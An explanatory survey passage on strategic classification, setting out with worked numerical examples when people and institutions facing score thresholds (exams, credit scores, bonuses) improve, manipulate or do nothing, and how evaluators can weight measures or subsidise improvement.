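# Improving, manipulating or giving up: how agents respond to threshold-based evaluation

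## What does scoring against thresholds involve, and how can an agent respond?

Threshold-based evaluation sorts people or organisations into categories by whether a score reaches a cutoff. Universities admit applicants whose marks are high enough, lenders approve borrowers above a certain credit score, and education authorities reward or sanction schools according to their pupils' test results. Those being evaluated often know roughly where the cutoff lies and care which side they land on, so they change their behaviour. Economists have studied this behaviour for decades as a problem of incentives. Computer scientists took it up more recently as *strategic classification*, the study of decision rules whose subjects know the rule and change their scores in response.

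A simple case is a student who needs 60 marks out of 100 to enter an advanced mathematics course. The school wants to know how well the student understands mathematics, but nobody can observe understanding directly, so the school sets an exam. The student is the *agent* and the school is the *evaluator*. Understanding is the *attribute*, the true quality the evaluator cares about. The exam mark is the *score*, 60 is the *threshold*, and the place on the course is the *reward*.

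### Improvement, manipulation and doing nothing

Suppose the student would get 52 if she sat the exam today. She can study until she understands enough mathematics to earn 60. This is *improvement*, effort that raises both the attribute and the score. She can instead memorise the answers to old papers in the hope that the questions are repeated, or copy from a neighbour. This is *manipulation*, effort that raises the score but not the attribute. Or she can do nothing, score 52 and stay out of the course.

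"Making an effort to reach the threshold" therefore describes two quite different activities, and the school cannot tell them apart from the mark. Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026), in *Multi-Level Strategic Classification*, write this down compactly. Let $x$ be the agent's attribute before any effort, $a^+$ the amount of improvement and $a^-$ the amount of manipulation. Then

attribute after effort $= x + a^+$

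score $= x + a^+ + a^-$

Starting from 52, the student can reach 60 with eight points of improvement, eight points of manipulation, or three points of improvement and five of manipulation. Her understanding ends up at 60, 52 or 55 respectively, but the school sees 60 in every case. Huang and colleagues also assume that a point of manipulation costs the agent less than a point of improvement. The same assumption appears in most of this literature. It is often plausible, but it is not part of the definitions of improvement and manipulation.

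Manipulation need not be dishonest. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that children whose parents own more books do better at school. If an admissions office used this pattern, some parents would soon buy books and leave them unread. They would break no rule and deceive nobody about how many books they own, but the purchase would do nothing for the child.

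### Hard cases: seven ways to prepare for a test

The distinction is easy to apply to studying and copying, but much of what people do when facing a threshold lies between the two. In *Measuring Up*, the education researcher Koretz (2008) sorts test preparation into seven kinds: working more effectively, teaching more, working harder, reallocation, alignment, coaching and cheating. Here the agent is a teacher or school under pressure to raise pupils' scores, and the attribute is the pupils' mastery of the whole subject.

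Better teaching methods, more teaching time and harder work are improvement, at least up to a point. Koretz doubts that cancelling young children's recess helps anyone, and thinks an excessive workload can put pupils off learning. Cheating is plainly manipulation. Reallocation, alignment and coaching are harder to classify, because each can produce real gains, inflated scores or both.

Reallocation means shifting time and other resources towards what the test covers. It is ambiguous because a test is a small sample from a large subject. Koretz imagines an employer who tests applicants' vocabulary with 40 words, and a stranger who teaches every applicant those words just before the test. The applicants do learn the words, but the employer can no longer infer anything about the size of their vocabularies from their scores.

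Moving teaching time to tested material can be pure manipulation or partly improvement, depending on how much pupils lose in the untested material. In a made-up example, mathematics consists of algebra and geometry in equal parts, and the test covers only algebra. A teacher moves some hours from geometry to algebra, and pupils gain 10 points in algebra. If they lose 10 points in geometry, the score rises by 10 but the attribute, which is the average of the two, does not change. This is pure manipulation by the definition above, although every pupil has learned some algebra. If they lose only 4 points in geometry, because they were already comfortable with it, the attribute rises by 3, so the teacher has produced 3 points of improvement and 7 of manipulation. If they lose 14, the attribute falls by 2, an outcome that is worse than manipulation and that the basic definitions don't name.

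The answer also depends on what the evaluator wants the score to stand for. Koretz (2015), in *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability*, points out that moving time from an untested subject to mathematics does not distort the mathematics scores. Pupils know more mathematics, and the scores reflect it. But if the evaluator cares about education as a whole, the school may not have improved.

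Alignment means matching teaching to the published standards on which the test is also based. Koretz rejects the common view that this protects against inflated scores, and considers it reallocation. In his view, a test that follows the standards is still a limited sample, so whether scores are inflated depends on how much the neglected material matters.

Coaching inflates scores by concentrating on small details of the test itself. A pupil who has drilled the tested algebra at least knows that algebra, whereas a coached pupil may not know even the tested material. Koretz reports that one preparation book for the Massachusetts tests suggested answering questions on Pythagoras' theorem by memorising the most common whole-number sides of right-angled triangles, such as 3, 4 and 5. A pupil who does this gets the question right but cannot use the theorem on any other triangle. A little coaching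 can, however, make scores more accurate. Young children who have never filled in a machine-read answer sheet will score below what they know, and a few minutes of practice with the sheet corrects this. Such practice is strictly speaking manipulation, since it raises the score without improving the attribute being measured, but an evaluator should welcome it.

Koretz distinguishes good preparation from bad by whether the gain also appears in other measures of the same subject and in performance outside school. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, formalise a similar test by asking what the attribute the measure is meant to track would have been had the agent changed the measured quantity in this way. Their example is a software company that favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects. An applicant who contributes more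 in order to get hired is improving if contributing makes people better engineers, but manipulating if good engineers merely happen to contribute more. The applicant's behaviour and intentions don't determine which it is, and the company may not know either. Miller and colleagues add that the labels tend to carry a moral judgement, usually from the standpoint of whoever runs the system. The answer-sheet case shows that this judgement does not always follow from the definition.

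### Why a threshold differs from a sliding reward

Under a smooth reward, every extra point benefits the agent, but under a threshold, an extra point helps only if it takes the agent from failing to passing. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025) makes the same distinction. In some models the agent's benefit is the score itself, and in others it is a fixed amount that the agent gets only by passing.

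Suppose three students would score 30, 57 and 85, and each gets five more points. If the school paid one unit of reward per point, all three would gain five units. If it pays 40 units for reaching 60 and nothing otherwise, the student on 57 gains 40 units and the other two gain nothing. She needs three of the five points to pass, so two alone would earn her nothing. But students do not know their marks in advance, so for anyone near the threshold each extra point improves the chance of passing. Five more points don't change the result for students far below the threshold, who still fail, or far above it, who would have passed anyway.

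Managers with bonus targets face the same calculation. Jensen (2003), in *Paying People to Lie*, describes a heavy-equipment maker whose managers shipped unfinished machines from England to the Netherlands and finished assembling them in a warehouse near the customer, at great expense, to book the sale in the right quarter. They got their bonuses, but the company made less money. At another firm, managers who realised in November that they would miss the year's target announced the largest quarterly loss in the company's history. This fits Jensen's account of people who have no hope of reaching a threshold, because a worse result loses them nothing this year and bringing costs forward into this year makes next year's target easier. These are anecdotes, and Jensen concedes that evidence on the overall cost is thin. More systematic evidence that thresholds affect behaviour comes from Kuhn and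 a co-author, who studied small retail sales teams and found that sales bunched heavily at the level that earned a lump-sum bonus.

Jensen proposes making pay purely linear, with no jumps or bends. This removes the reason to move a sale from January into December, because the sale earns the same in either month. But his claim that linear pay gives managers no reason to game the system seems too strong, because they can still gain by inventing sales. If faking a point is easier than earning one, an agent has a reason to fake points all the way along the line. Thresholds differ in that they concentrate the temptation on agents just below them and leave everyone else with little reason to do anything.

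Thresholds also suit some decisions that are inherently yes or no, such as whether a student gets a place on a course. And in one benchmark case, no rule does better than a threshold. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, the economist Holmström (2016) considers an agent who can exert only one kind of effort, with results that reveal the effort exactly. The employer can then pay a fixed wage for results at or above the efficient level and nothing below it, and the agent will choose that level. The possibility of manipulation undermines this scheme by adding a second kind of effort, so a result above the threshold no longer proves that the agent did the work.

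### The order of play

Most models of these situations follow a sequence that Podimata sets out. The agent starts with an attribute that the evaluator does not see. The evaluator announces a rule and commits to it. The agent, who knows the rule and her own attribute, decides what to do. The evaluator then observes the score and applies the rule. Game theorists call this a *Stackelberg game*, in which one player publicly commits to a strategy before the other moves.

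At the third step, the agent chooses her *best response*, the action with the highest payoff under the announced rule. Her payoff is the value of the outcome minus the cost of reaching it. She can always do nothing at no cost, so she acts only if doing so gives her a higher payoff. In the model of Hardt and colleagues, rejection is worth −1 to the agent and acceptance +1. Crossing the threshold therefore gains her 2, so an agent who starts below it acts only if she can cross it at a cost of less than 2.

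An evaluator that commits to a threshold has to consider how agents will respond before choosing it. If a school announces a pass mark of 60 and then finds that suspiciously many students scored exactly 60, it cannot raise the mark to 65 for that year.

Podimata acknowledges that it is an idealisation to assume agents know the full rule, since people adapt to rules they have seen only in part. But keeping the rule secret does not reliably stop agents from adapting to it. Hardt and colleagues note that information leaks, and that outsiders can often work out a rule by watching who gets accepted. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, add that secrecy favours insiders who know how the system works over others.

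### Several levels

Many evaluations have more than one threshold and test the same agent repeatedly. Suppose a student in the second class of a language school takes a test at the end of term. She moves up to the third class if she scores 75 or more (*promotion*), drops back to the first if she scores below 50 (*relegation*), and otherwise stays where she is. Huang and colleagues use this structure, with a higher reward at each level. A test moves the agent by at most one level, so even a perfect score takes the student only to the third class. Agents can't fall below the bottom level or rise above the top one.

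In their model, a result in the middle band is inconclusive, and the evaluator declines to make a decision. A companion paper, *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026), replaces the fixed band with probabilities. The evaluator estimates the chance that the agent meets the standard for the level, and the closer that estimate is to one half, the more likely the agent is to stay at its current level.

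When an agent faces a ladder of tests, she may work or cheat to keep the level she has already reached, and what she learns for one test may carry over to the next.

### How strategic classification came to include improvement

Early computer-science work dealt with opponents such as spammers, and assumed that whatever one side gained, the other lost. Hardt and colleagues thought this described school admissions poorly, since both sides are happy when a good student gets in, and they proposed the announce-then-respond game instead. They saw *Goodhart's law* as underlying this game. The law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control.

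Their model, however, treats every response as manipulation. The evaluator aims to classify each agent correctly by the attribute she had before responding, and nothing she does can change that attribute. This is right for the attic full of books, but it gives an odd result for the mathematics student. She could study her way to a real 60, and admitting her would still count as a mistake.

Kleinberg and Raghavan made this objection in 2019. In their model, the evaluator wants certain forms of effort and has to find a rule under which the agent chooses them. Miller and colleagues gave the causal definition the same year. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) shows that an evaluator who does not know which measured quantities affect the attribute can find out by observing what happens when agents change them.

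An evaluator's assumptions about strategic behaviour affect where they set the threshold. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) compares three evaluators who each use a single score and want to make as few errors as possible. The lowest threshold is set by the evaluator who ignores strategic behaviour, and the highest by the one who treats all of it as manipulation. The threshold falls between these two when the evaluator allows for the possibility that agents who raise their scores become better qualified, though in special cases the thresholds can coincide.

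Shrivastava and colleagues assume that an agent who raises her score to 60 is as likely to be qualified as someone who had 60 all along. That is reasonable if she raised it through coursework or professional training, but not if she did so with books she never read. The assumption also means she can't choose how much she improves, because that is determined by how much she raises her score. Huang and colleagues treat improvement and manipulation as separate actions, account for the effort each takes, and let the agent choose how much of each to do.

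## At a single threshold, who improves, who manipulates and who does nothing?

When improvement and manipulation are separate actions, each with its own effort per point, an agent can find her best response to a threshold with simple arithmetic. Suppose the threshold is 10 and passing is worth 6 units of effort to her. A point of manipulation takes 1 unit and a point of improvement takes 2. Her score equals her attribute before she makes any effort, there is only one test, and she doesn't care what happens after it.

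An agent who starts at 8 needs two points. Manipulation costs her 2 and leaves a net gain of 4, whereas improvement costs 4 and leaves 2, so she manipulates. An agent at 5 needs five points. Improvement would cost her 10, which is more than the reward, but manipulation leaves a net gain of 1, so she manipulates too. An agent at 3 needs seven points, which would cost more than the reward whether she improved or manipulated, so she does nothing.

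| Starting attribute | Net gain from manipulating | Net gain from improving | Best response | Best response if manipulation were impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 2 | manipulate | improve |
| 7 | 3 | 0 | manipulate | improve |
| 5 | 1 | −4 | manipulate | do nothing |
| 3 | −1 | −8 | do nothing | do nothing |

The last column assumes that an indifferent agent, like the one at 7, chooses to act. Without manipulation, a reward of 6 is enough to justify gaining up to three points, so agents at 7 or above improve and the rest do nothing. With manipulation, the same reward justifies gaining up to six points, so everyone from 4 upwards passes. Agents between 7 and 10 therefore no longer improve, while those between 4 and 7, who would otherwise fail, pass without being any better.

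Every agent who acts ends up with a score of exactly 10, because gaining too few points to reach the threshold, or more than are needed, would take effort and bring no reward. *Incentive Mechanisms for Strategic Classification and Regression Problems* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves this for a general version of the model. The same rule is still standard in recent work such as *The Active and Noise-Tolerant Strategic Perceptron* (Balcan and Beyhaghi, 2025), where an agent crosses the threshold with as little effort as possible if the reward outweighs that effort, and otherwise stays put. Effort therefore jumps at the lowest starting score from which agents act. An agent at 4.1 fakes 5.9 points, almost the largest effort anyone makes, while an agent at 3.9 makes no effort.

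### Why moving the threshold does not produce improvement

Raising the threshold to 12 doesn't make anyone improve, and neither does raising the reward to 10. The higher threshold moves the range of manipulators from 4–10 to 6–12. The higher reward widens the range, so that everyone from 0 upwards manipulates.

An agent who plans to make a point of improvement can always replace it with a point of manipulation. Her score and reward stay the same, and she saves 1. She can repeat the swap until no improvement is left. So if both routes raise the score equally and manipulation takes less effort per point, no threshold produces improvement in a single round. Huang and colleagues trace this result to 2021 and 2022 papers by Kun Jin and co-authors, and treat it as the central difficulty for one-round models.

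The argument applies to any reward that depends only on the score, with or without a threshold. Jin and colleagues find that agents also choose the route that takes the least effort when the reward rises steadily with the score.

The condition is stricter when the evaluator measures several quantities. For each way of improving, Jin and colleagues look for the mix of actions that raises every measured quantity at least as much with the least effort. If manipulation can match every way of improving with less effort, no rule can get agents to improve. If one way of improving has no substitute that takes less effort, the evaluator can weight the measured quantities so that agents choose it.

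The result also assumes that each further point costs the same as the last. The first few faked points may be easy and later ones hard, as when a student has memorised the likeliest exam questions and has to start on the unlikely ones. Suppose that $m$ points of manipulation cost $m^2/2$ and $i$ points of improvement cost $i^2$, so that each further point of either kind costs more. An agent at 7 now does best with two points of manipulation and one of improvement, at a total cost of 3. Three points of manipulation would cost her 4.5, and three of improvement 9. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that costs of this general shape can produce partial improvement. The one-round result therefore rules out improvement only when manipulation continues to cost less than improvement however much of it the agent does, which is plausible for hiring someone to sit the exam and less so for memorising old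 papers.

### Subsidising improvement

If the threshold can't change the agent's choice, the evaluator can try to change the prices. Jin and colleagues propose that the evaluator announce a discount on improvement along with the rule, such as cheaper tutoring or exam preparation. The discount must make improvement at least as good value as manipulation. When both routes raise the score equally, the smallest discount that works is the difference between the two prices, which in the example is $2 - 1 = 1$ per point.

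With this discount, the agent at 8 pays 2 to improve by two points, and the evaluator pays the other 2. Her net gain is 4, the same as if she manipulated, and the model assumes that indifferent agents choose to improve. A cautious evaluator would pay slightly more than 1 per point to avoid relying on that assumption. The agent at 5 improves by five points, for which she and the evaluator each pay 5. The agent at 3 still does nothing, because the seven points she needs would cost her 7 even with the discount.

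The evaluator could instead raise the cost of a faked point to 2, say by supervising the exam more closely. Agents would again prefer improving to manipulating, but only those at 7 or above would find it worthwhile. Agents between 4 and 7 would stop manipulating and do nothing. The subsidy gets them to improve too, but the evaluator has to pay for it.

Whether a subsidy is worthwhile depends on how much the evaluator values each point of improvement. Suppose a student's chance of coping with the advanced course is 20% if her true level is 5, 50% at 8 and 90% at 10, and a student who copes is worth 6 to the school. All three students would get in anyway, by manipulation if necessary. Subsidising the student at 8 to reach 10 costs 2 and raises her chance by 40 percentage points, which is worth 2.4, so the school gains 0.4. Subsidising the student at 5 to reach 10 costs 5 and raises her chance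 by 70 points, which is worth 4.2, so the school loses 0.8.

Jin and colleagues show that this pattern holds whenever the chance of being qualified rises faster and faster as the attribute approaches the threshold. An evaluator acting in its own interest then subsidises only agents close to the threshold, which it can do by capping the total discount, and agents further away keep manipulating. US credit scores partly fit this condition, because the chance of repayment rises slowly at the lowest scores, then steeply, and then levels off. In simulations with these scores, the lender gained less from the subsidy as improving became more expensive relative to manipulating, which is also when agents had more reason to manipulate. The scores and repayment rates were real, but Jin and colleagues chose the costs of improving and manipulating.

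A subsidy's effect depends on what it pays for. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) presents an earlier model in which the evaluator pays a share of a disadvantaged group's costs, but the group can only manipulate. In the example above, halving the cost of manipulation would let every agent from 0 upwards pass without changing anyone's attribute. A bonus for high scores would have the same flaw here, since faked points earn it too.

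The scheme therefore requires the evaluator to pay for improvement without paying for manipulation, and Jin and colleagues assume this is possible. A tutoring voucher comes close, but a tutor can spend the hour teaching mathematics or teaching tricks for the particular exam, which Koretz would call coaching. The more easily a supplier can pass off manipulation as improvement, the more the subsidy pays for manipulation.

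Jin and colleagues also prove that when improvement costs one group more than another, a self-interested evaluator's subsidy widens the gap in how much the two groups improve, because the evaluator gets more for its money from the group with lower costs. They then consider a third party, such as a government, that runs the scheme and charges the evaluator for the more accurate decisions. The third party earns more from agents near the threshold than it spends on them, and it can spend the surplus on agents whom the evaluator would not have subsidised. If it aims only to maximise total improvement, it too favours the group with lower costs, but it can narrow the gap if it aims at equal outcomes.

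### When neither route is certain to work

In the models so far, an agent can raise her score by exactly as much as she needs. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) drops this assumption. An agent chooses to manipulate, improve or do nothing. Manipulation and improvement each have a fixed cost and raise her score by a random amount, and she knows the odds of each amount. Improvement costs more, but for any number of points, it is at least as likely as manipulation to raise her score by that many or more. The agent compares the cost of each action with the reward for passing multiplied by the increase in her chance of passing.

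Suppose the threshold is still 10 and the reward 6. Manipulation costs 1.5 and adds between 0 and 8 points, while improvement costs 3.75 and adds between 4 and 8, with every amount in each range equally likely. An agent at 6 needs four points. Manipulation gives her an even chance of getting them, so its expected net gain is $0.5 \times 6 - 1.5 = 1.5$. Improvement is certain to succeed, and its net gain is $6 - 3.75 = 2.25$, so she improves even though manipulation costs less.

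Alhanouti and Naghizadeh work out everyone's choice by finding the scores at which an agent is indifferent between two actions:

- The *opt-in point* of an action is the lowest score at which it is worth taking rather than doing nothing. Here it is 4 for manipulation, because an agent at 4 needs six points and has a one-in-four chance of getting them, worth exactly the 1.5 that it costs. For improvement it is 4.5.
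- The *flip point* is the score at which the two actions are equally good while both might still fail. Here it is 5, where each leaves an expected gain of 0.75.
- The *risk-taker point* is the score above which an agent prefers cheap manipulation that might fail to improvement that is certain to succeed. Here it is 7, where each leaves 2.25.

Agents below 4 do nothing, those between 4 and 5 manipulate, those between 5 and 7 improve, and those between 7 and 10 manipulate. Changing only the cost of improvement produces the other two patterns that Alhanouti and Naghizadeh identify.

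| Cost of improvement | Do nothing | Improve | Manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (2.25) | below 3.5 | 3.5 to 9 | 9 to 10 |
| Moderate (3.75) | below 4 | 5 to 7 | 4 to 5 and 7 to 10 |
| High (5) | below 4 | nobody | 4 to 10 |

When improvement is cheap, agents far from the threshold choose it because manipulation is unlikely to take them far enough. When it is moderately expensive, the furthest agents who still act manipulate instead, because manipulation costs less, though it is unlikely to work, and improvement isn't worth its price to them. When improvement is very expensive, it is never worth the extra money. Moving the threshold shifts the boundaries between agents who improve, manipulate and do nothing, but it doesn't change which of these patterns applies. An evaluator who expects these responses will still usually choose a different threshold from one who doesn't.

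In all three patterns, agents just below the line manipulate. An agent at 9.5 needs only half a point, and manipulation gets her there with a probability of about 94%. Improvement would remove the 6% risk of failure, which is worth about 0.38 to her, but it costs at least 0.75 more than manipulation. The closer she is to the line, the less the extra certainty is worth, while the difference in cost stays the same.

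Alhanouti and Naghizadeh suggest a parallel with reports that students who cheat tend to have higher grades. This is weak support, because a student's average grade is a poor indicator of how far she is from any particular cutoff.

The gamble near the line also depends on manipulation almost always raising the score at least a little. If agents caught manipulating fail outright, being closer to the threshold does not reduce their risk. In the example where improvement is easy, agents right next to the line would switch to improvement once the chance of being caught exceeded one in eight, because the expected loss would then exceed the 0.75 they save by manipulating. Where improvement is moderately hard, the chance would have to exceed three in eight. An evaluator worried about near misses may therefore do better to check scores just above the line than to move the line.

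In this model, some agents further from the threshold improve because each agent can manipulate only once and only so far. Even with no uncertainty, a student who needs four more points but can copy at most two points' worth of answers has to learn something. Uncertainty explains the gambling near the threshold.

Alhanouti and Naghizadeh support their assumptions about cost and effect with figures from consumer credit. Borrowers can improve by repaying on time or taking out a small loan designed to build a credit record. They can manipulate by paying to be added to a stranger's well-run account, which is called renting a tradeline. Improvement typically adds 45 to 85 points and costs around $390, while manipulation adds 7 to 45 points and costs around $300. At the middle of each range, improvement costs about $6 a point and manipulation about $12. Because improvement costs less per point,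 the one-round result against improvement may not apply to credit scores. But the figures come from official reports, news stories and companies' websites, and they leave out the months of discipline that regular repayment takes.

The model also favors improvement in that an unqualified agent who chooses it always becomes qualified, even if her score stays below the threshold. In *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (Xie, Zuo and colleagues, 2024), improvement can fail and manipulation can be discovered. Agents know whether they are qualified but not what they would score. An unqualified agent can try to become qualified, or she can manipulate by passing off a qualified person's performance as her own, for instance by hiring an imposter to sit the exam. Doing nothing is not an option in this model.

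Suppose 80% of qualified people pass the exam, as do 40% of those who study without becoming qualified. If studying works half the time, a student who studies has a 60% chance of passing. If the school catches one imposter in ten, a student who hires one has a 72% chance. Manipulation is then more effective, contrary to Alhanouti and Naghizadeh's assumption. If studying works 80% of the time and the school catches 30% of imposters, the chances are 72% for studying and 56% for cheating. The effort or expense of each route differs from person to person, so some students choose each route in both cases.

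Xie and colleagues find that if the success rate of improvement and the detection rate of manipulation add up to at least 100%, a higher threshold always increases the share of agents who manipulate, because improvement gradually loses its advantage as passing becomes unlikely by either route. If the two rates add up to less than 100%, the share first rises and then falls as the threshold increases.

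### Do people respond as the models assume?

Every agent in the example got the same reward, as in Balcan and Beyhaghi's model. But a place on the advanced course may be worth 12 to a student who needs it for her degree and only 1 to one who is just curious. If improving and manipulating take as much effort as in the first example, the student who needs the place would manipulate even from 3, for a net gain of 5, while the curious one would do nothing even from 8, two points short of the threshold. Who passes then depends partly on how much each student values the place, so some students who pass understand less than some who fail.

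Differences in reward do not lead agents to improve, because if manipulation is cheaper than improvement, it is cheaper whatever the reward. Differences in cost can, because some people feel bad about cheating or have more to lose if someone finds out. If manipulation costs such a person 3 per point and she starts at 8, she will improve, for a net gain of 2. The result that agents do not improve applies only to those for whom manipulation is cheaper, so a population may contain many improvers even if manipulation is cheaper on average.

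The models also assume that agents know the rule. Credit scorers often keep theirs secret for fear of manipulation, and Hardt and colleagues accept that accurate decisions may sometimes require secrecy. But agents can also misjudge a published rule. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024) studies agents who misjudge how much each part of a score counts.

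Suppose a college weights CVs at 70% and cover letters at 30% and sets a threshold of 60, but applicants believe the two count equally. An applicant with 50 for her CV and 70 for her letter thinks she has 60 and does nothing, but her true total is 56 and she fails. Another has 70 and 46. She thinks she has 58 and works to raise it, although her true total of 62.8 is already enough. A third has 40 and 70, and raises each by five points to reach what she thinks is 60. Her true total is only 54, so she fails despite her effort, which never happens in the basic model. Others overshoot, give up on a threshold they could have reached, or work towards one they can't reach.

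Ebrahimi and colleagues show that such mistakes can hurt the evaluator, even though agents who misread the rule are worse at exploiting it. If the mistakes cause more qualified agents than unqualified ones to fall short, the evaluator loses good candidates and would have been better off with agents who understood the rule perfectly.

To see how well people respond to a published rule, Ebrahimi and colleagues recruited 100 people in September 2024 through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. They asked each person to advise a relative on preparing a college application that an AI system would assess. A bar chart truthfully showed how much each part of the application counted. Participants had ten hours to divide among the parts. For any part, each of the first four hours raised its score by 5 points, each of the next four by 2.5, and each further hour by 1. The researchers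 randomly assigned participants to one of four versions of the task. The application had either two or four parts, and these counted either about equally or very unequally.

When the parts counted about equally, 35 of 52 participants found the best division of their time, compared with only 6 of 48 when the parts counted unequally. Adding parts also made the task harder, and just 1 of 24 participants found the best division with four unequal parts. With two unequal parts, the best division was eight hours on the CV and two on the cover letter, but participants gave the CV about two hours too few on average. With four, they gave the most important part about four hours too few, and 18 people spent time on a LinkedIn profile when the best division gave it none. Some participants also favoured whichever part started with the lowest score, even when it counted no more than the others.

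These results are evidence against perfect optimisation, since people made mistakes even though they could see the whole rule. But the task took about five and a half minutes and concerned an imaginary relative. Someone whose own place depended on the answer might think harder or ask for advice. Participants also had no stated cutoff and no way to cheat, so the study does not test whether people manipulate when manipulation is easier, or whether those just below a threshold gamble.

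Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), cited by Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, come closer to observing manipulation. They found that people present themselves as more analytical when they believe an algorithm is assessing them, which looks like an effort to raise their score without becoming more analytical. But people can change how they come across in minutes, while becoming more analytical takes far longer, so the finding can't show which they would choose if both were realistic options.

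## Can the choice of what is scored make improvement the better route?

With a single score, an agent who can raise it with less effort by manipulating than by improving has no reason to improve. Scoring several things can change this, because the same effort may raise more than one score. A student who understands the material does better on both the test and the homework, whereas cheating on the test doesn't raise the homework mark. Kleinberg and Raghavan work out when this advantage is large enough to make studying the best choice, even if it raises each mark more slowly than cheating does.

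### A test and homework

In their model, the agent has a fixed budget of effort to divide among several actions. The evaluator sees only the resulting marks. A graph connects each action to the marks it raises, with a number on each line for how much a unit of effort adds. For a class with a test and homework, the graph might contain these numbers:

| Action | Test points per hour | Homework points per hour |
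|---|---|---|
| Studying | 2 | 2 |
| Cheating on the test | 3 | 0 |
| Copying homework | 0 | 3 |

The teacher chooses how much each mark counts. If the test has weight $w$ and homework has weight $1-w$, an hour of cheating adds $3w$ to the final grade and an hour of copying adds $3(1-w)$. An hour of studying adds 2 whatever the weights. Studying is therefore the best use of every hour as long as $w$ is between one third and two thirds. With equal weights, a student with ten hours earns a grade of 20 by studying and 15 by any mixture of cheating and copying. If the test counts for 80%, she can get 24 by cheating for all ten hours.

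Now suppose that cheating and copying each add 5 points an hour. The test can count for at most 40% without giving the student a reason to cheat, and homework can count for at most 40% without giving her a reason to copy. The weights have to add up to 100%, so no weighting prevents both. She can replace an hour of studying with 24 minutes of cheating and 24 minutes of copying, which add the same two points to each mark and leave her 12 minutes to spare.

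In general, let studying add $s_T$ points an hour to the test and $s_H$ to homework, and let cheating and copying add $c_T$ and $c_H$. Replacing an hour of studying takes $s_T/c_T$ hours of cheating and $s_H/c_H$ hours of copying, so the teacher can get the student to study only if

$$\frac{s_T}{c_T}+\frac{s_H}{c_H}\ \ge\ 1.$$

The sum is 4/3 in the first case and 4/5 in the second. When it is exactly 1, the student is indifferent at the right weights, and by assumption she studies.

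Kleinberg and Raghavan describe the same pattern in restaurant rankings. A restaurant can pay for good reviews or pay people to check in, but better food brings in both reviews and visitors. A review site that balances the two measures makes improving the food more attractive to the restaurant.

### Why weights are enough

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this test works for any number of actions and marks. If the agent can replace the desired effort with other effort that does at least as well on every mark and takes less time, no rule that rewards higher marks will bring about the desired effort. Otherwise, some weighted sum of the marks will. More complicated formulas add nothing, because a weighted sum works whenever any *monotone* rule does. A rule is monotone if higher marks never hurt the agent and some higher mark always helps. For example, grading students on the lower of their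 two marks would not defeat the five-point cheat, because five hours of cheating and five of copying give 25 on both, against 20 for studying.

The replacement argument is half of the proof. The other half shows that suitable weights exist whenever replacement fails, using a standard result about linear optimisation called duality. Suppose the teacher sets the weights so that no action earns a weighted score of more than 1 an hour. Duality implies that the most studying can earn under such weights equals the least time, in hours, in which the student could match an hour of studying using any mixture of actions. If she can match it in 0.8 hours, studying earns at most 0.8 an hour and some other action earns more. If no mixture matches it in less than an hour, there are weights at which studying earns 1 an hour and no action earns more.

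The result also holds when marks become harder to raise as they get higher. These diminishing returns change which weights the teacher needs, but not whether suitable weights exist.

Getting an agent to do several good things at once is harder. Suppose an hour of reading practice adds 3 points to a reading test, an hour of writing practice adds 3 to a writing test, and an hour learning tricks that work on both tests adds 2 to each. The teacher can get pupils to practise reading by counting only the reading test, or writing by counting only the writing test, but she cannot get the same pupil to practise both. A pupil would have reason to do both only if the tests counted equally, and then an hour learning tricks would add 4 points in total, compared with 3 for an hour of practice. With many possible actions, finding the best combination an evaluator can bring about is NP-hard, meaning no known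 method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

The theorem concerns one agent, or a group whose members all turn effort into marks at the same rates. Alon, Dobson and colleagues (2020), in *Multiagent Evaluation Mechanisms*, allow the rates to differ between agents. Weighted sums are then not always enough, as Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues (2022) note in *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve*. Suppose one student gains 5 points an hour by cheating but only 1 by copying, and another the reverse. The test must count for at most 40% to make the first study and at least 60% to make the second study, so no weighting works for both. Grading on the lower mark gets both to study, because each is bad at either cheating or copying.

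### Cutting the weighted score at a threshold

Kleinberg and Raghavan leave open what happens when the outcome is pass or fail, but part of their answer still applies. Suppose the teacher weights the two marks equally and passes everyone with a grade of at least 12. With the numbers in the table, a student starting from nothing needs six hours of studying or eight of cheating and copying, so studying still takes less effort. As with a single score, she stops at 12, or does nothing if passing isn't worth six hours of work to her.

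The teacher also has to combine the marks before applying the threshold. Suppose the teacher instead requires 12 on each, and a student already has 12 for homework and 6 for the test. The student needs only test points, which would take three hours of studying or two hours of cheating, so she cheats. Under the combined rule, her grade would be 9, and she could reach 12 with an hour and a half of studying or two hours of cheating, so she would study.

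Where agents start can also affect how an evaluator should weight the characteristics it scores. In *Maximizing Welfare with Incentive-Aware Evaluation Mechanisms*, Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues (2020) consider an evaluator who wants to raise the average quality of a population but sees only some of the characteristics that make up quality. If the reward rises steadily with the score, the best weights follow the importance of the visible characteristics, and the evaluator needn't know anything about the population. Those weights can be a poor choice when the reward depends on passing a threshold, because only agents close to the threshold respond.

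Suppose a college values persistence, writing and mathematics equally but observes only writing and mathematics. All applicants write equally well, their mathematics levels are spread evenly over 20 points, and none will make more than one point's worth of progress to get in. If the college scores only writing and sets the bar one point above everyone's current level, every applicant improves by a point. If it weights writing and mathematics equally, at most about 7% of applicants are within reach of the bar, and the total improvement is at most a twentieth as large. Ignoring mathematics raises applicants' overall quality more because it puts all of them within reach of the bar, but it gives the college no way to pick out the best applicants.

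### Choosing the right applicants and encouraging improvement

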